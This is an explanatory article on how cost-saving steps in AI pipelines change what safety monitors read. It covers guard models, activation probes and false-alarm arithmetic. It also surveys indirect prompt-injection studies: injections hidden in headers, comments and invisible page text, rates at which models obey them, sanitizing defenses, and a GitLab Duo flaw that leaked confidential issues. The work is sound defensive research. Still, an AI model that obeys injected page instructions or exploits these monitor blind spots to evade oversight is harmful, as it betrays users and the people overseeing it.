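# What safety monitors miss when cost-driven pipelines filter and route inputs

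## How a cost-saving AI pipeline works and where its monitors sit

An AI pipeline is the chain of programs and models that turns a user's request into an answer. The main component is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies and issue commands to other software. Companies that run AI services add cheaper components that shorten the material before it reaches the model or route it to one of several models. They also add monitors, which are automated checks that flag inputs, outputs or actions that look unsafe. The cost-saving components often run before the monitors, so a monitor may check a shortened or rewritten version of what the user or a website supplied.

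### Tokens and the price of reading

Language models process text in small units called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so a 750-word article is roughly 1,000 tokens. A model does some computation for every token it reads or writes, so developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge by the token, at a higher rate for output than for input. Some models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, which OpenAI bills as output.

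On OpenAI's enterprise rate card, GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest text model listed. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices close to Astra's for the model of that name, at $8 and $40. A service with millions of requests a day therefore has good reason to send its models fewer tokens and to reserve the expensive model for requests that need it.

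A monitor that is itself a large model has to read those tokens a second time. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that checking every interaction with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost. The cost grows quickly for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by calling tools such as a browser or an email program. If a task has twenty steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the finished record has 40,000 tokens, but a monitor that rereads the whole record at every step reads 420,000. That costs $4.20 per task at Astra's input price, or about $0.78 if the monitor gets the discounted rate for text it has already processed. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, consider running a second model at each step often impractical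 because of the delay and expense.

### One web page on its way through the pipeline

Suppose a traveler asks an assistant to check a hotel's web page to see whether the hotel still allows free cancellation and, if so, to cancel by email. The pipeline below combines existing parts, though few products will have all of them in exactly this order.

A program first fetches the page. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, an average 10-kilobyte page comes to about 2,500 tokens, a large documentation page to 25,000, and a research paper in PDF form to 125,000. Developers can set a limit, and the tool cuts off any text beyond it. The tool does not support pages that a browser builds by running scripts. In a version dated February 2026, the model can also write a short program to remove fetched text that seems irrelevant before the rest enters the context window, the amount of text a model can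 work with at one time. The hotel's page may therefore lose some of its content before any model reads it.

Text cleaning comes next. Web pages arrive as HTML, which is full of tags, menus and scripts that control how the page looks and behaves. Many pipelines convert it to Markdown, which keeps headings and links but uses much less text. *Introducing Markdown for Agents* (2026), a post by Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, takes up 16,180 tokens as HTML and 3,150 as Markdown. If the hotel's page were the same size, a million readings of it at Astra's input price would cost $161,800 as HTML and $31,500 as Markdown. Such changes to an input before a model reads it are called preprocessing, which includes stripping markup, extracting text and cutting length.

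A small model may then summarize what is left. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, works roughly this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, the main model does not see the full text of most pages. It sends a question to a second model, which processes the page and returns only an answer. This answer can omit anything the question did not cover. When Claude Code uses its built-in page-reading agent, that agent runs by default on a model from Anthropic's small, inexpensive Haiku line. In the hotel example, only forty words on cancellation terms might be passed on. Long sessions are similarly shortened by context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary so that work can continue.

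A cost router now picks the model that will do the job, mainly to save money. A question about cancellation terms is easy, and a million readings of the cleaned page would cost $315 at Luna's price. (Some services also use a safety fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model so that the answer can do less harm.) The model that the router picks is the acting model, which answers the user or takes actions. It reads the traveler's request and whatever remains of the page, then writes either a reply or a tool call, a structured command that other software carries out. Here the tool call sends the email.

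### Where the checks are, and what they read

Monitors can sit at three points along this route. An input check reads material before the acting model does, an output check reads the reply before the user gets it, and an action check reads a proposed tool call before any software executes it. A monitor's view is the material it receives after all the earlier processing.

That view can be narrow on purpose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two monitors. One scans the results of tool calls, including fetched web pages, and adds a warning if the content looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. The other checks actions before they run, except routine ones such as reading files. Anthropic gives this second monitor only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the fetched pages and the agent's own prose so that hostile text on a page or a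 persuasive excuse from the agent cannot influence its decision. Anthropic accepts that, as a result, if the agent acts on an identifier the user never mentioned, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent found it somewhere or made it up. In the hotel example, a monitor of this type would receive the traveler's request and the drafted email. It could confirm that the traveler had asked for a cancellation, but could not check whether the hotel's page offered a free one.

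Monitors also differ in how they are built. One kind, the guard model, is a separate language model or text classifier that developers train or prompt to check text. Kramár and colleagues tested a prompted version, in which a program attaches the text to fixed instructions, sends both to a language model and reads the verdict from the reply. Since a guard model needs only text, an operator can give it the raw page, the cleaned page or the summary.

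An activation probe works from inside the acting model. While a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, which it normally uses once and throws away. A probe is a very small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. In the simplest case it computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w and b are weights that the probe has learned from labeled examples, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the score p passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. The acting model has already done the expensive part of the work. Even the more elaborate probe of Alfano and colleagues has only about 350,000 adjustable weights, where large language models have many billions. The arrangement also fixes the probe's view. A probe on the acting model depends on what that model has read, so it cannot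 recover a passage that fetching, cleaning or summarizing took out beforehand.

Operators often combine the two in a classifier cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute reads everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. The share of traffic it passes on is the escalation rate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a weak first stage can be good enough because its alarms lead to a second look rather than a refusal, so it can raise many of them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the extra compute used by the company's monitors fell from 23.7% to about 1% with a cascade of this kind.

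### Rare harms and false alarms

Monitors look for threats from users, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and for threats from outside. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines a prompt injection as an attack in which a third party slips malicious instructions into the conversation. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in outside content, such as a web page or email, and the AI system may follow them as if the user had given them. Someone who can edit the hotel's page, or perhaps just post a review there, could try to redirect the traveler's assistant this way. A human visitor might notice nothing, since some of the injections that *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) catalogs are in parts of a page that browsers do not display.

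Two numbers describe how well a monitor copes. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The two pull against each other, because a lower alarm threshold catches more of both. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate sounds respectable, and on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases about 99 of every 100 alarms would be correct. Real traffic is nothing like that test set. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that ten million requests come in:

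| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 99,999 |
| Let through | 10 | 9,899,901 |

The monitor raises 99,999 false alarms and 90 true ones, or about 1,100 false alarms for each true one. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and a harmful share p, the number of false alarms per true alarm is

f (1 − p) / (r p)

Recall of 100% would hardly help, because there would still be 1,000 false alarms for each true one. For false alarms to merely equal true ones at 90% recall, the monitor could flag no more than about one in 111,000 harmless requests.

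Measurements on real detectors show the same pattern at much higher rates of attack. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a decent detector, which ranks attacked sessions above harmless ones 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The calculated figure for attacks in 0.1% of sessions is about 250. At the 2% rate, the share of alerts that were correct also depended on the harmless sessions, falling from 11.7% when all of them were ordinary to 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. An accuracy figure is therefore difficult to interpret without a description of the harmless cases. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-moderation service, accounts for the effect of the harm rate by reporting how many flags would be correct at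 assumed rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, alongside the results on balanced sets.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If each of those 99,999 alarms blocked a customer, the operator would probably raise the threshold and give up some recall. The operator can tolerate many more false alarms if each one only triggers a second check or prompts an agent to try another approach, as a blocked action does in Claude Code's auto mode. The operator can also check less often. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defenses against fraud and impersonation, suggests reserving some checks for high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. In its hypothetical example, a defense stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with one in 1,000 harmless interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, 47.4% of the defense's interventions are justified.

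All these figures assume that the monitor reads the same kind of input in use as it did in testing, and cost-saving steps can break that assumption. Suppose the developers of the monitor with 90% recall measured that figure on full web pages, but the operator now gives it summaries, and in half of the harmful cases the summary leaves out the passage that reveals the harm. The monitor still flags 90% of the cases where the passage survives, but only about 1% of the others, the same rate as for harmless text. Its recall drops to about 45%. The operator would have trouble noticing, because total alarms in ten million requests would fall only from 100,089 to about 100,045.

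The numbers in this example are invented. A passage missing from the monitor's input does not always mean a missed danger. If the cleaning step deletes an injected instruction from both the acting model's input and the monitor's, the instruction can't mislead the acting model. The monitor can miss a danger when harmful content, or its effect on an earlier model, continues through the pipeline but the evidence of it doesn't reach the monitor. This could happen at half a dozen places between the hotel's server and the sent email.

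## When the monitor and the acting model read different versions of an input

Let x stand for everything that arrives for a task. In the hotel example, x is the traveler's request plus the web page exactly as the hotel's server sends it. The acting model reads a processed version, a(x), and the monitor reads another, m(x), called the monitor's view. Here a and m each stand for all the cutting, cleaning and summarizing done before the input reaches that reader, so a pipeline with three monitors can have three different views of one page. These versions can also vary by chance, because a small model may summarize the same page differently on two runs.

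Whether a lost passage is dangerous depends mostly on how the monitor's version of the input, m(x), compares with the acting model's version, a(x). The monitor may read the same text as the acting model, less of it, or more.

### Same text, less text, more text

A guard model gets the same version as the acting model if it reads the cleaned page just before the acting model does. An activation probe always works from the same version. When the versions match, losing a passage is usually harmless.

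There are two exceptions. First, an earlier model may have read an injected instruction before it disappeared. For instance, a small model summarizing the page might obey the injection and write a false summary. Second, the loss of text can itself cause harm. If the traveler asked the assistant to check back before canceling and a summary drops that sentence, the acting model may cancel without asking, and a monitor that reads the same summary would find nothing wrong.

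The monitor often receives less of the input than the acting model, and some services offer this as a feature. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, lets developers tag the parts of an input that its monitors (Amazon calls them guardrails) should check. According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, "Content outside of input tags isn't processed by guardrails." AWS presents this as a way to improve performance and cut costs, and suggests leaving out search results from trusted sources and earlier conversation that the monitors may already have checked. That is reasonable if the sources are trustworthy. But if a developer left the hotel's page outside the tags, any injection on it would reach the acting model unchecked.

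Length limits can also leave a monitor reading less of an input than the acting model does. Model Armor, a screening service from Google Cloud, checks up to 65,536 tokens for prompt injections, while a research paper PDF can run to 125,000. If it finds nothing in a longer text, it reports that it skipped the check, and the operator's software must not treat that as a clean result. Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier for the same purpose, reads only 512 tokens at a time. Meta recommends splitting longer inputs and scanning every piece, which means five pieces for an average web page of 2,500 tokens.

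A monitor that reads the raw HTML while the acting model reads only the cleaned text may raise an alarm over an instruction that the acting model never receives. This is a false alarm for the task at hand, but the operator may still want to know that someone has planted an injection on the page. Reading the raw HTML also costs more. For a page like Cloudflare's post, the monitor would read about five times as many tokens as the acting model.

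### A limit that no monitor can beat

If processing turns a harmful page and a harmless one into exactly the same text, the monitor cannot flag the harmful one more often than the other. It can flag both, flag neither or flag at random, and a larger or better-trained monitor would have the same limitation.

Usually processing only makes the two kinds of page more alike, and the total variation distance measures how alike they are. Imagine every possible yes-or-no test on a text, such as whether it mentions a password or whether it is longer than 300 words. For each test, compare the share of harmful texts that pass with the share of harmless texts that pass. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any test can produce. It is 0 if no test does better than chance and 1 if some test separates the two kinds perfectly. If P is the distribution of harmful texts and Q the distribution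 of harmless ones,

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)|

where A can be any set of texts.

A monitor is one of these tests. If A is the set of texts that it flags, then P(A) is its recall and Q(A) is its false-positive rate. It follows that

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies this inequality to software for detecting AI-written essays. Suppose one student's natural writing is at a distance of 0.05 from AI text, and the university accepts at most a 1% chance of falsely accusing any student. The software can then catch at most 6% of AI-written essays. Better software would not raise that limit, so Garland recommends collecting other evidence, such as drafts or an oral defense.

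For a monitor in a pipeline, P and Q describe the texts after processing. The distance between them can be smaller than it was before processing, but never larger. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) gives this rule in a form that also covers randomized processing, including summaries by a language model. The rule holds because anyone with the original page could process it and then run the test, so every test on the processed text is also a possible test on the original.

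Now take the earlier monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and suppose that 40% of injections lie wholly in text that cleaning removes from its view. If what remains of those pages looks like any harmless page, the monitor's overall recall is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 54.4%

The monitor's recall exceeds its false-positive rate by 53.4 percentage points, and no monitor that reads the same version of the pages could widen that gap beyond 60. Even a monitor that caught every visible injection would have to flag 75% of harmless pages to reach 90% overall recall.

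The limit can also be far higher than the recall any test can achieve, especially at low false-positive rates. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) makes this point about tests of whether a particular record was in a model's training data. With a distance of 0.10 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limit on recall is 10.1%, but the best possible test may have much lower recall.

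How dangerous a recall of 54.4% is depends on which version of the page the acting model reads. The table shows what happens to 1,000 pages with injections under four arrangements, assuming the monitor catches 90% of visible injections whether or not the page has been cleaned.

| Monitor reads | Acting model reads | Injections that reach the acting model | Of those, the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
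| Full page | Full page | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cleaned page | Cleaned page | 600 | 60 |
| Cleaned page | Full page | 1,000 | 456 |
| Full page | Cleaned page | 600 | 60 |

The monitor has the same overall recall in the second and third rows, but more than seven times as many injections reach the acting model undetected in the third. Cleaning the page for both models is safer here than cleaning it for neither. In the last row, the monitor also flags 360 injections that never reach the acting model.

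### The same fault in conventional software

Programmers knew about such mismatches long before language models. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of software flaws maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, has had entries on them since 2006. *CWE-179* covers programs that check an input and then modify it, so that dangerous content can appear after the check. In one example, a program checks whether a file path begins with an approved folder and only then works out where the path leads, which may be outside that folder.

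Two narrower entries cover different changes made after the check. In MITRE's *CWE-180*, the program converts the input to a standard form, as it does with the file path. In *CWE-181*, it deletes part of the input, which can join the remaining characters into a sequence that the check would have rejected. MITRE advises programmers to convert and clean an input before checking it. Most reports of these errors involve file paths, but MITRE says that "the concept applies whenever validation occurs."

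In these examples the check reads the original input, so a checker that knew exactly how the program would convert the path could work out where it led. The check fails because it tests one version of the input while the program uses another. A guard model that reads a page before conversion can fail in the same way on tags and encoded characters that the acting model later receives as plain text. Checking after cleaning solves this problem only if the acting model also reads the cleaned version. If it still reads the full page, the pipeline matches the third row of the table.

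### Evidence that the monitor sees but misjudges

A monitor can also reach the wrong verdict when it has all the evidence. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages added to each. The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, ranging from about 3% to 24% across models, and on average 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Adding just one passage caused most of this effect. Prompts that took account of the added passages helped only slightly, as did having the models reason for longer.

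Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, formally separate the limits of a text from the errors of the monitor reading it. They study monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. An ideal monitor makes the best possible use of this text, so no other monitor can be more accurate with the same text. If the reasoning contains no information about the harm beyond what is in the prompt, even the ideal monitor gains nothing by reading it. Real monitors do worse than the ideal for two reasons. The "information gap" means that the monitor misunderstands how the reasoning leads to the output, although the name wrongly suggests that text is missing. "Elicitation error" means that the monitor would misjudge the output even if it knew exactly what the output was. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation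 error to be the larger problem with current models. They suggest more capable monitors or more computation per check, but neither would recover a passage that the monitor never receives.

An operator can find out which failure is at work by keeping the monitor fixed and changing only what it reads. Denamganaï (2026) made such a comparison in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, with a language model as the judge. The judge had to pick the true description of a conversation from a set of fluent descriptions, where the false ones differed from the true one by only one or two claims. It read either the conversation itself or an English explanation that one model had written from another model's activations. A score of 0% meant the judge did no better than with shuffled evidence, and 100% meant it ranked the descriptions perfectly.

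The judge scored between 92% and 100% when it read the conversation, but when it read the explanation it scored 12% for one of the two models in the study and about 25% for the other. The judge and the questions were the same, so the change in input caused the drop. Each explanation describes the activations at a single point in the text, which discards much more than a summary of a web page does. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary summary would lose, but the same comparison would work just as well for summaries. If a monitor misses an injection in the cleaned page and catches it in the full one, the cleaning caused the miss. If it misses the injection in both, the operator probably needs a better monitor.

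### When a monitor does better with less

Much of the text that cleaning removes is clutter, which can mislead a monitor, as the Wikipedia passages did. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger found that leading language models missed dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. A monitor may therefore do better on a cleaned page or a good summary than on the original, even if the theoretical limit has fallen.

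Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, explain how both can be true. An ideal classifier that knows the exact probabilities can never gain from processing. A real classifier has to learn from a limited number of examples, and irrelevant detail in them makes it less accurate. Turgeman and Tirer study a simple case in which each example is a list of numbers drawn from one of two overlapping groups. The classifier estimates the average of each group from its training data and assigns a new example to the nearer average. They prove, at least under an approximation for long lists, that for any finite amount of training data, some way of shortening the lists lowers the classifier's error.

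Processing inputs before classifying them can greatly reduce errors. For lists of 1,000 numbers, with 50 training examples per group and group averages four standard deviations apart, Turgeman and Tirer's formula gives an error rate of about 14.4%. If processing reduces each list to 100 numbers and keeps the whole difference between the groups, the error rate falls to about 3.8%. The ideal classifier's error rate is 2.3% in both cases.

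The processing in the proof keeps everything that distinguishes the groups. Text cleaning isn't guaranteed to do this, because its designers usually want to save tokens or make the page easier to read, and a passage removed for those reasons may contain the injection. The net effect on a monitor depends on how much it gains from reading clearer text and how much it loses from the missing passages.

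Suppose a monitor catches 70% of injections in full pages and 95% of those that survive in cleaned pages, with a false-positive rate of 1% in both cases, while the acting model always reads the full page. If cleaning hides 10% of injections from the monitor, its overall recall rises to 85.6%, even though the upper limit on recall minus the false-positive rate falls to 90%. If cleaning hides 40%, recall drops to 57.4%. The break-even point is about 27%, so an operator who wants to know whether cleaning helps has to count the injections that are hidden from the monitor but that the acting model still reads.

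## Injected instructions in comments, headers and metadata

Web pages contain text that browsers never display, such as programmers' comments, metadata written for search engines, and headers that the server sends before the page. Most of the injections found on the public web are in this hidden text, so a monitor that reads only the displayed page would miss them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026) gives a detailed count. Soheil Khodayari, Bhupendra Acharya and two colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injections, then tested whether language models followed a sample of them.

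### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

The researchers worked mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched about half of its October 2025 collection, which covered 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a machine-learning detector over so many pages would have cost too much, so they looked for fixed phrases. They collected typical wordings from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then added variants with synonyms, for a total of 3,963 phrases.

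Such phrases also appear in tutorials, software documentation and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped similar matches, inspected them by hand, and kept those that worked as an instruction to an automated reader. But they accepted every match in HTTP headers, the technical lines that precede a page, because they assumed no standard header would contain such a phrase. That assumption is sensible, but about half of the final total depends on it.

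Of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 were real injections. They were on 9,676 pages, or about one address in 124,000, which is close to the one harmful request in 100,000 assumed in the earlier false-alarm example. Another 10,674 pages had only harmless matches, so a monitor using the phrase list would have wrongly flagged about one harmless page in 112,000, or roughly one for each page it correctly flagged. Few monitors have a false-positive rate that low, but the list's recall is unknown.

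The search could find an injection only if it used one of the phrases, so it probably missed those that were disguised, unusually worded or not in English. It also could not read text inside images. Common Crawl has little content from behind logins, and a site can show an AI agent a different page from the one it shows a crawler. The researchers therefore treat their total as a lower bound.

The choice of search phrases also affects what the injections appear to have in common. The study reports that 99% of them tell the model to drop its current task, and that 54 templates account for 95% of cases. But many of the search phrases were commands to drop a task, so subtler injections could be common on the web and still be absent from the data.

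### Where the injections are and who puts them there

The researchers added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. They retrieved only responses that already matched a phrase, so these additions help describe injections but not estimate how common they are.

| Location | Injections | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
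| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% | 1,648 |
| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% | 330 |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% | 76 |
| Comments in the page's code | 675 | 4% | 48 |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% | 68 |

Structured data is a machine-readable description of the page, mostly for search engines. A hotel might use it to list prices and ratings. Of the metadata cases, 213 were in meta tags, which supply details such as the summary shown when someone shares a link, and the other eight were in page titles. The researchers class all these locations, except the ordinary page elements, as never shown to a reader. The locations classed this way hold 10,779 injections, or 70% of the total.

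Text in an ordinary page element can also be hidden, for example if it is the same color as the background. In January 2026 the researchers loaded the pages with such injections in a browser to check how many were hidden. By then 1,583 of the 4,608 injections were gone, and pages with another 86 would not load. Of the remaining 2,939, they classed 2,703 as hidden and 236 as visible. Some of their tests were loose. For example, they counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, a threshold from accessibility guidelines, so some of it may have been just hard to read.

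About 45% of the injections in Common Crawl are in headers, compared with 75% in the material from Censys and Shodan. These injections reach the model only if the pipeline passes headers on. A fetching program that gives the model just the body of the page removes all of them, even if nobody planned it as a defense.

Site operators had placed 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that others had submitted for publication, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other posts by visitors.

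Many of these operators are trying to keep AI systems away rather than to harm the people who use them. The study counts 4,093 injections meant to protect copyrighted or personal material and 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors. The largest group, with 8,894 injections, is meant to disrupt AI systems, mainly by making them produce junk. Another 1,521 promote a product, a source or a person, and only 13 are meant to extract confidential data. Some injections have more than one purpose. A monitor that flags all of them would correctly detect injections, but it would often be flagging something like a copyright notice. Whoever runs the monitor has to decide whether such cases count as harmful before measuring recall.

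Injections also tend to stay in place. About two-thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection at that time. The study cites a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

### How the format of a page changes the result

The researchers next tested whether these injections work. They randomly chose 100 with different wording and took one page for each. They prepared every page in four formats and asked 13 language models to summarize it, which made 5,200 runs. The plain text version was the page's words without the HTML tags. The HTML version kept the tags, scripts and comments, and the raw response added the headers. The snapshot described the page's structure after a browser had rendered it.

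The researchers read every response to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarizing the page. They also counted runs that ended in an error, which the last column of the table excludes.

| Format | Followed the injection | Ended in an error | Followed it, among completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Rendered snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
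| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

According to the researchers, this happens because plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. In HTML, comment tags or styles that make text invisible show that a sentence is hidden. After conversion to plain text, the same sentence looks like any other on the page, so the model is more likely to treat it as legitimate.

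They caution that the low figures for HTML and raw responses don't necessarily mean that the models resisted the injections. Those formats are much longer, and many pages exceeded the amount of text a model could accept, so the model produced no usable summary. These failures probably account for only part of the gap, since it remains large among the completed runs. Small models failed most often and were also the most likely to follow injections, so models might have followed injections more often in the failed runs than in the others. But even if they had done so in 8% of the failed runs, the highest rate for any class of model in any format, the overall rate would be about 2.7% for HTML and 2.3% for raw responses, still below the 3.9% for plain text.

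Other explanations are possible. An injection may have more influence in a short text because it makes up more of the text. Some formats may also have left out some injections, since only the raw response includes headers and a snapshot can omit elements that the browser doesn't display. A stricter test would remove only the signs of hiding and keep each page's length and wording the same.

The counts are also small, with models following the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs. Because the same 100 injections appeared in every format, a few effective ones could have strongly influenced the percentages.

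Small models, with up to eight billion parameters, followed injections in 4.2% of runs, compared with 0.6% for medium-sized models, 1.2% for large ones and 0.6% for the two closed models of undisclosed size. On plain text, the rate was 8.0% for small models and between 2.4% and 3.4% for the other classes. Converting pages to plain text and using a small model to summarize them both save money, but this combination had the highest rate of followed injections.

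Some models pointed out the injection without being asked. Closed models did this in 25.1% of runs, medium models in 20.7%, large models in 13.8% and small models in 4.8%. A model told to look for injections would probably report more of them, so these rates are not estimates of recall. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These results come from one simple task, and the study did not test whether an injection that distorts a summary would also lead an agent to take a harmful action. One of the two closed models was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and more recent models may behave differently.

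### Deleting hidden text before a model reads it

A pipeline can delete hidden text instead of preserving the signs that it was hidden. This is one form of what programmers call sanitizing, and it uses the page's tags to find the hidden sentences and remove them. Conversion to plain text is easily confused with sanitizing because it also makes a page shorter and cleaner, but it deletes the tags and can leave the hidden sentences in place.

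In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) measured how much this helps. Their benchmark covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model with the question. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with injections in five kinds of location and harmless counterparts for comparison. They tested four fairly old open models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and told them not to follow instructions in the retrieved passages.

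The study compared three defenses. A sanitizer removed hidden elements and risky attributes from the HTML. Normalization converted unusual characters to standard ones and deleted zero-width characters. A citation rule required every sentence of the answer to cite a retrieved passage, and the system rewrote any sentence that did not. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model followed an injection.

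| Location of the injection | No defense | Sanitizing | Normalization | All three defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Text descriptions of images | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers (ARIA) | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Text with zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
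| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitizing alone cut the average success rate by nearly half. It worked well in three of the five locations but made almost no difference to injections that used screen-reader labels or zero-width characters. The screen-reader injections seldom worked even without a defense, so an operator who installs only a sanitizer would remain exposed mainly to the zero-width ones. Normalization, which is also cheap, stopped most of those.

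No sanitizer of this kind could have stopped every attack, because it keeps visible text and about half of the test pages had visible injections. Of the attacks that still succeeded after the defenses, 49% used instructions in the page's ordinary text, 31% involved invisible or look-alike characters inside code blocks, and 20% occurred where the user's own question resembled the injected task. The citation rule did the most to reduce successful attacks from visible instructions.

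Guo and Wei also put the same injections into 2,350 real pages from blogs, product documentation and forums. The injections succeeded 22.7% of the time with no defense, 12.0% with sanitizing and 4.3% with all three defenses, similar to the earlier results. Injections that testers had adapted succeeded more often under every defense, but the defenses ranked in the same order.

These success rates are far higher than the 3.9% in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, partly because the two studies used different injections and models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* used injections found on real websites, many of them crude and aimed at web crawlers, while Guo and Wei used injections written for a benchmark. Guo and Wei's results are a better guide to how much a defense helps than to how often injections will succeed on the open web.

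Sanitizing added only 31 milliseconds to a typical response of about one second, and normalization added five. With both in place, the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. The loss could be larger for some uses. For example, if a hotel gives its cancellation terms in an image, a language model without vision may be able to read only the image's text description, which a strict sanitizer might delete.

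A sanitizer also has to recognize hidden text, which it can't always do from the page's code alone. The style that hides a sentence may be in a separate file, or a script may move the sentence after the page loads. Khodayari and colleagues therefore opened each page in their sample in a browser and waited 30 seconds for it to finish changing, which would be slow for a service that reads millions of pages. Guo and Wei did not test pages that scripts change after loading.

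Pages must be sanitized before they are converted to plain text. Conversion saves money by shortening the page, but it also removes the tags that mark a sentence as hidden, which the sanitizer relies on.

### Stripping or flattening for one model or both

Together, the two studies give some idea of what happens when a monitor and an acting model read the same version of a page or different versions, though neither included a separate monitor.

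Deleting hidden text for both the acting model and the monitor has the most direct support. Guo and Wei's results show that it reduces the number of injections the acting model follows. If the sanitizer runs before any model reads the page, including a small model that writes summaries, the monitor can concentrate on visible injections, which sanitizing doesn't remove.

If the pipeline flattens the page into plain text for both models, the monitor gets every word that the acting model gets. In the format experiment, flattening gave the worst results of the four formats for the acting model. Because so many of the injections in the study were hidden, the researchers suggest treating invisibility itself as a warning sign, but neither model can do this once hidden and visible sentences look alike. How much this harms a monitor depends on how well detectors handle different formats, which the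 experiment did not measure.

In the remaining case, the pipeline removes hidden text from the monitor's input, but the acting model reads the full HTML. Neither study tested this, but a rough calculation is possible for 1,000 injections like those in the web study. It assumes that the monitor flags 90% of the injections it sees, and that the acting model follows injections at the rates in the format experiment, wherever they are on the page.

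When the acting model and the monitor both get flattened text, the acting model follows 39 injections and the monitor misses about four of them. When the acting model gets the full HTML and the monitor gets only the displayed text, the acting model follows 11. But at least 70% of the injections are outside the displayed text, so the monitor misses at least eight of the 11, and nearly all of them if the browser check is accurate. The acting model is safer in the second setup, but at least twice as many successful injections go undetected.

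Giving the monitor the full HTML too would reduce the number to about one, but the monitor would have to read many more tokens. Deleting the hidden text from both models' inputs avoids the extra tokens, provided the sanitizer can find that text.

### Flaws in assistants that read hidden text

Human reviewers can also see less than the AI does. Someone reviewing a proposed code change usually reads it as the website displays it, while an AI assistant may receive the underlying text, including comments the website hides. Software companies have had to fix flaws that involved such differences.

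Programmers use GitLab to store code and review each other's changes, sometimes with the help of an AI assistant called Duo. GitLab (2025) disclosed that an attacker with an account could have leaked sensitive information from confidential issues, which are private records of bugs and planned work, by hiding prompts in the comments on a proposed change. The flaw affected Enterprise Edition versions from 17.9 onward, and GitLab released fixes on November 12, 2025. An outside researcher had reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty program, and GitLab rated its severity at 3.5 out of 10.

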